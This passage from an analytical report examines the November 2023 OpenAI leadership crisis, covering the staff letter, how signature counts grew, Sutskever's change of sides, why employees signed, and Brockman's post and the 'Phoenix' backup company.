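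The remark that Murati had known about the removal since the night before seems to have done her little harm. By Monday she openly supported Altman, and her colleagues were complaining that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive.

### From the first resignations to Altman's return

Three senior researchers resigned on Friday night, according to The Information: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had worked at OpenAI for seven years. The report doesn't give a time, so they may have quit before or after the post. The Information linked their departures to Altman's firing and Brockman's resignation. Both were public by late afternoon, so the three men did not need the post to decide to resign.

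Altman and the directors spent the weekend negotiating over his return. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

He also said that the directors had discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

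On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision and saying that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency" had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently this statement. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, according to Field's description of the trial exhibits.

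Altman wrote that he and Nadella had rejected a "configuration" that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to, and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". When he later asked how things were going, Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and had picked a "rando twitch guy", Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

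By Monday morning Shear had the job, and Microsoft had announced a new AI research team led by Altman. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft", although both were back at OpenAI two days later. Nadella offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's employees.

The staff letter came out the same day. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They criticized how the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board, and wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman already knew about the letter. In the overnight texts, he had asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board, and she had replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

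Reports of how many people signed differ mainly because the number kept rising:

- WIRED's first count, which survives in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, was 490.
- The journalist Kara Swisher gave 505 out of 700 employees, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*.
- WIRED had 738 by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, out of about 770.
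- The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 out of 770 by the end of Monday.
- Field's figure of more than 750 covers the following days as well.

Swisher's figure of 700 for the whole staff looks too low, since the later reports all give about 770. Assuming 770 employees, the share who had signed rose from about 64% at the first count to 97% by Monday night.

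Sutskever also signed the letter. Shortly before it came out, he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company, as PYMNTS reported. Murati took his signature as a sign that the board was close to resigning, and said so to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

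She was too optimistic. Without Sutskever, the independent directors still had three votes on a board of four, and they held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Meanwhile, some OpenAI investors were exploring legal action to force a reversal.

Altman returned on 22 November. He testified that the board had invited him back and that he agreed because he "cared about the mission and the people". Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included vetting a new board with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider.

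### Why so many employees signed

The best evidence that the post influenced employees is their letter, which said the directors had "removed" Brockman from the board. This matches the post and not the announcement. Most signatories probably learned of his removal from Brockman, either directly or through the press. But Murati and Sutskever could also have told them, and many employees knew Brockman well enough to ask him.

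Other causes look stronger, starting with the directors' refusal to explain themselves. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", but they gave the staff only general statements about candor and transparency. Shear then ruled out one popular theory, writing that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", but offered no other explanation. The lack of detail probably also made Brockman's post more persuasive, because he gave times and names while the directors gave neither.

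Toner put part of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. Toner thought Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind". Employees might well have listened more to the directors if they had known that their interim chief executive had supplied much of the case against Altman. Brockman's brief mention of Murati made her role harder to guess.

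The criticism has some force, but the directors could have told employees themselves that senior executives had complained about Altman. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati defended her conduct, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She said she had acted quickly once she realized the decision could be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't.

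Loyalty to Altman must have mattered too, although it is hard to separate from self-interest, since both gave employees a reason to sign. Press reports at the time described a pending sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own equity that weekend, but this is weak evidence of how his colleagues felt, since he also said he had not expected them to feel strongly about the firing either way.

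Microsoft's offer explains the size of the revolt better than its origin. It let employees threaten to resign with little risk of being out of work, and nearly all of the signatures came after it. But Pachocki, Madry and Sidor had quit on Friday without any such offer.

If the post did affect the outcome, it most likely did so through Sutskever. Brockman had named him, the press had focused on him, and he was the only one of the four directors to change sides in public. But according to Fortune (2026), Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. That fits his account of the weekend, in which he had already disagreed with the independent directors about Anthropic and about whether OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission. Public blame may have added to the pressure, but nothing in the reported testimony shows that it did.

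Fortune (2024) attributed Altman's return to pressure from investors and employees, which seems right. Both groups could see without the post that OpenAI risked losing its leaders and most of its staff.

### Phoenix and "greater things"

Brockman gave a longer account of the crisis on *The Knowledge Project*, a podcast by the website Farnam Street. Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026) dates the episode to 22 April 2026. According to a machine-generated summary, Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, he said that the situation seemed wrong to him and that he resigned after a brief conversation with his wife.

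The morning after the post, Brockman and others met at Altman's house and designed a backup company called "Phoenix", according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. In that summary, he and Altman started planning a venture as soon as he resigned. This makes it more likely that the post's last line, "greater things coming soon", referred to a new company. If so, Brockman was also telling employees and investors that they would soon have somewhere else to go.

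The evidence is inconclusive, because the design work came after the post and the line could have been ordinary reassurance. Farnam Street's description of Phoenix as a "backup" also suggests the group hoped to return to OpenAI. Altman's "plan b" on Sunday night could have meant Phoenix, the Microsoft team or both.

Brockman also said the scale of the staff's support surprised him, according to the summary. If so, he did not expect a revolt when he wrote the post. The post partly supports this, since he did not ask readers to do anything for him or Altman. But he was a defendant when he gave the interview, and a spontaneous revolt made him look better than an organized one would have.

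Nothing shows that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, or any other adviser to Altman shaped Brockman's post. The New Yorker reported that advisers urged Altman to use social media. Chesky told him to "fight back at least a little more" after Altman raised the idea of a new start-up, according to a newspaper account that Futurism summarized.
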